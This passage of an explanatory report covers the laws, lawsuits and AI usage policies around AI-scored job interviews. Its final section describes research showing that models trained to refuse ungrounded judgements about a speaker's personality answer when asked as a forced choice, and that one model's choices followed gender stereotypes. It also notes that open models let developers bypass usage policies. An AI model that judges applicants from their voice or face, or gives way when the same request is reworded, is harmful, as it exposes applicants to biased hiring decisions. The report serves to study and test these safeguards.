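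American rules apply for different reasons, so the same interview may fall under one law because of its video and another because of the score drawn from it.

| Rule | What it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | AI analysis of recorded interviews | Tell applicants, explain how the AI works, get consent, delete recordings on request |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Voiceprints and scans of face geometry | Written notice and a written release |
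| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | AI in hiring and other employment decisions | No discriminatory effect, and notice that AI is in use |
| Maryland's facial recognition law | Facial templates made during an interview | A signed waiver from the applicant |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Scores that substantially assist or replace human judgement | A yearly bias audit, a published summary, notice to candidates |
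| California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025 | Automated decisions, including analysis of face, voice or word choice in online interviews | No discrimination, and records kept for four years |

The Illinois interview law is the only one of these laws written for recorded interviews. It applies to transcripts as well as faces, but it sets no penalty. The state's biometric law lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, but it doesn't cover a score based only on a transcript. Maryland's law is narrower still because it requires no waiver for a voice score, though a face-recognition embedding such as FaceNet512 looks like the kind of template it describes.

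New York City's audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by disability or age. For software that returns a continuous score, the auditor computes the share of each group that scores above the overall median and divides it by the highest group's share. If two groups of equal size have average scores 0.3 standard deviations apart, 56% of one and 44% of the other score above the median, a ratio of .79, just below the four-fifths guideline. If the employer invites only the top tenth of applicants, the ratio of invitation rates is about .59, which the audit doesn't report. The city requires no particular ratio and no evidence that the scores predict performance.

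In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues found published audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers they checked. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the employer decides whether its software counts as substantially assisting a decision.

In California, a separate set of privacy rules on automated decisions will require notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out from January 2027. Colorado's 2024 law, the broadest in any state, requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so employers there have to check which version is in force.

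### Lawsuits and complaints

Lie detector laws may be the greater threat to trustworthiness scores. Massachusetts bars employers from using lie detectors on applicants, and its definition of a lie detector includes any device whose results are used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. A 1988 federal law uses a similar definition and applies to most private employers.

An applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS under the Massachusetts law in 2023. He had recorded a HireVue interview that included questions about integrity. According to his complaint, software from another company, Affectiva, analysed his facial expressions, and the results helped CVS judge qualities such as honesty. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024, but the parties settled before a court decided whether a scored interview is a lie detector. The legal definition of a lie detector isn't limited to faces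 or voices, so it might also cover software that scores honesty from a transcript. These laws are much less likely to apply to a confidence score.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed complaints under disability law against the software company Intuit and HireVue on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman. She had applied for a promotion at Intuit and asked for human captioning in her HireVue interview. According to the complaint, Intuit refused, rejected her and sent her feedback that advised her to practise active listening. HireVue replied that Intuit hadn't used its AI scoring. If that is right, the complaint is about access to the interview rather than biased scoring.

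The ACLU (2026) filed another complaint on 6 October 2026, with California's Civil Rights Department, against the test company Criteria. The complaint is mainly about Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The European ban would not apply to Emotify, because it scores how well applicants read other people and doesn't judge their own faces or voices. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. If so, it would probably count as a medical examination or an inquiry about disability, which California and federal law forbid before a conditional job offer.

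That argument could extend to scores from recordings. If software marks applicants down for a flat tone or an averted gaze, their scores may partly reveal autism, but a court would have to accept that this makes an interview a medical inquiry. The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's AI video interviews, which the ACLU says may work less well for disabled applicants, people with accents and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers. The complaint asks the department to investigate these allegations.

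Vendors may be liable as well as employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company selling screening software could face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers that use it.

### AI companies' usage policies

Many newer systems run on general models whose developers set their own rules. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. They also prohibit inferring emotions at work and in education, with the same medical and safety exceptions as the EU's AI Act. Read literally, the first rule could forbid scoring personality from a transcript, which the AI Act permits. But it may be meant to cover only social scoring and profiling, the examples it lists.

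Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. An employer with a consent box on its application form might therefore comply. Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition is broader than the EU's, which covers only work and education.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI (2024) has no specific rule on judging personality. It forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment unless a human supervises them. Having a recruiter review the personality scores may satisfy it.

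Applicants can't enforce these policies because they are terms between a company and its customers. Developers can also avoid them by running an open model on their own computers. The systems by Hu and colleagues and by Zhang, Shan and colleagues both use such models.

### Do models refuse to judge a speaker?

OpenAI has also trained GPT-4o, a model that listens and speaks, to refuse such judgements. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report, uses the term "ungrounded inference" for conclusions about a speaker that the audio can't support, such as those about personality or intelligence. The model should refuse to say how intelligent a speaker is, for example, but may give a cautious answer about an accent.

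In OpenAI's test, an early version of GPT-4o behaved as intended 60% of the time and the released version 84%. The test covers questions about accent as well as personality, so the figure for personality alone could be higher or lower. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), an outside study, reports that the model also declined tasks such as identifying speakers and classifying their age.

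Later experiments suggest that models may answer when the question takes a different form. When Holtermann and colleagues made models choose between two descriptions of a speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices followed gender stereotypes, although the men and women had said the same words. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each matched at least half of the crowd's personality ratings, so they can't have refused more than half of the requests. The benchmark's clips also contain words and behaviour that might justify a guess, so it isn't a strict test of OpenAI's rule on voices.

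A better test would ask a model for the same judgement in several ways, such as a direct question, a forced choice, a number on a scale and a hiring manager's report. It would use recordings in which only the voice differs. It would also count refusals separately for each accent and gender, because a model that refused to judge some voices but rated others would introduce a new inequality.

Refusals make little difference to systems that don't use a model's written answers. The winners of the AVI Challenge, for example, use a large model only for its embeddings, so it never generates a reply that could contain a refusal.
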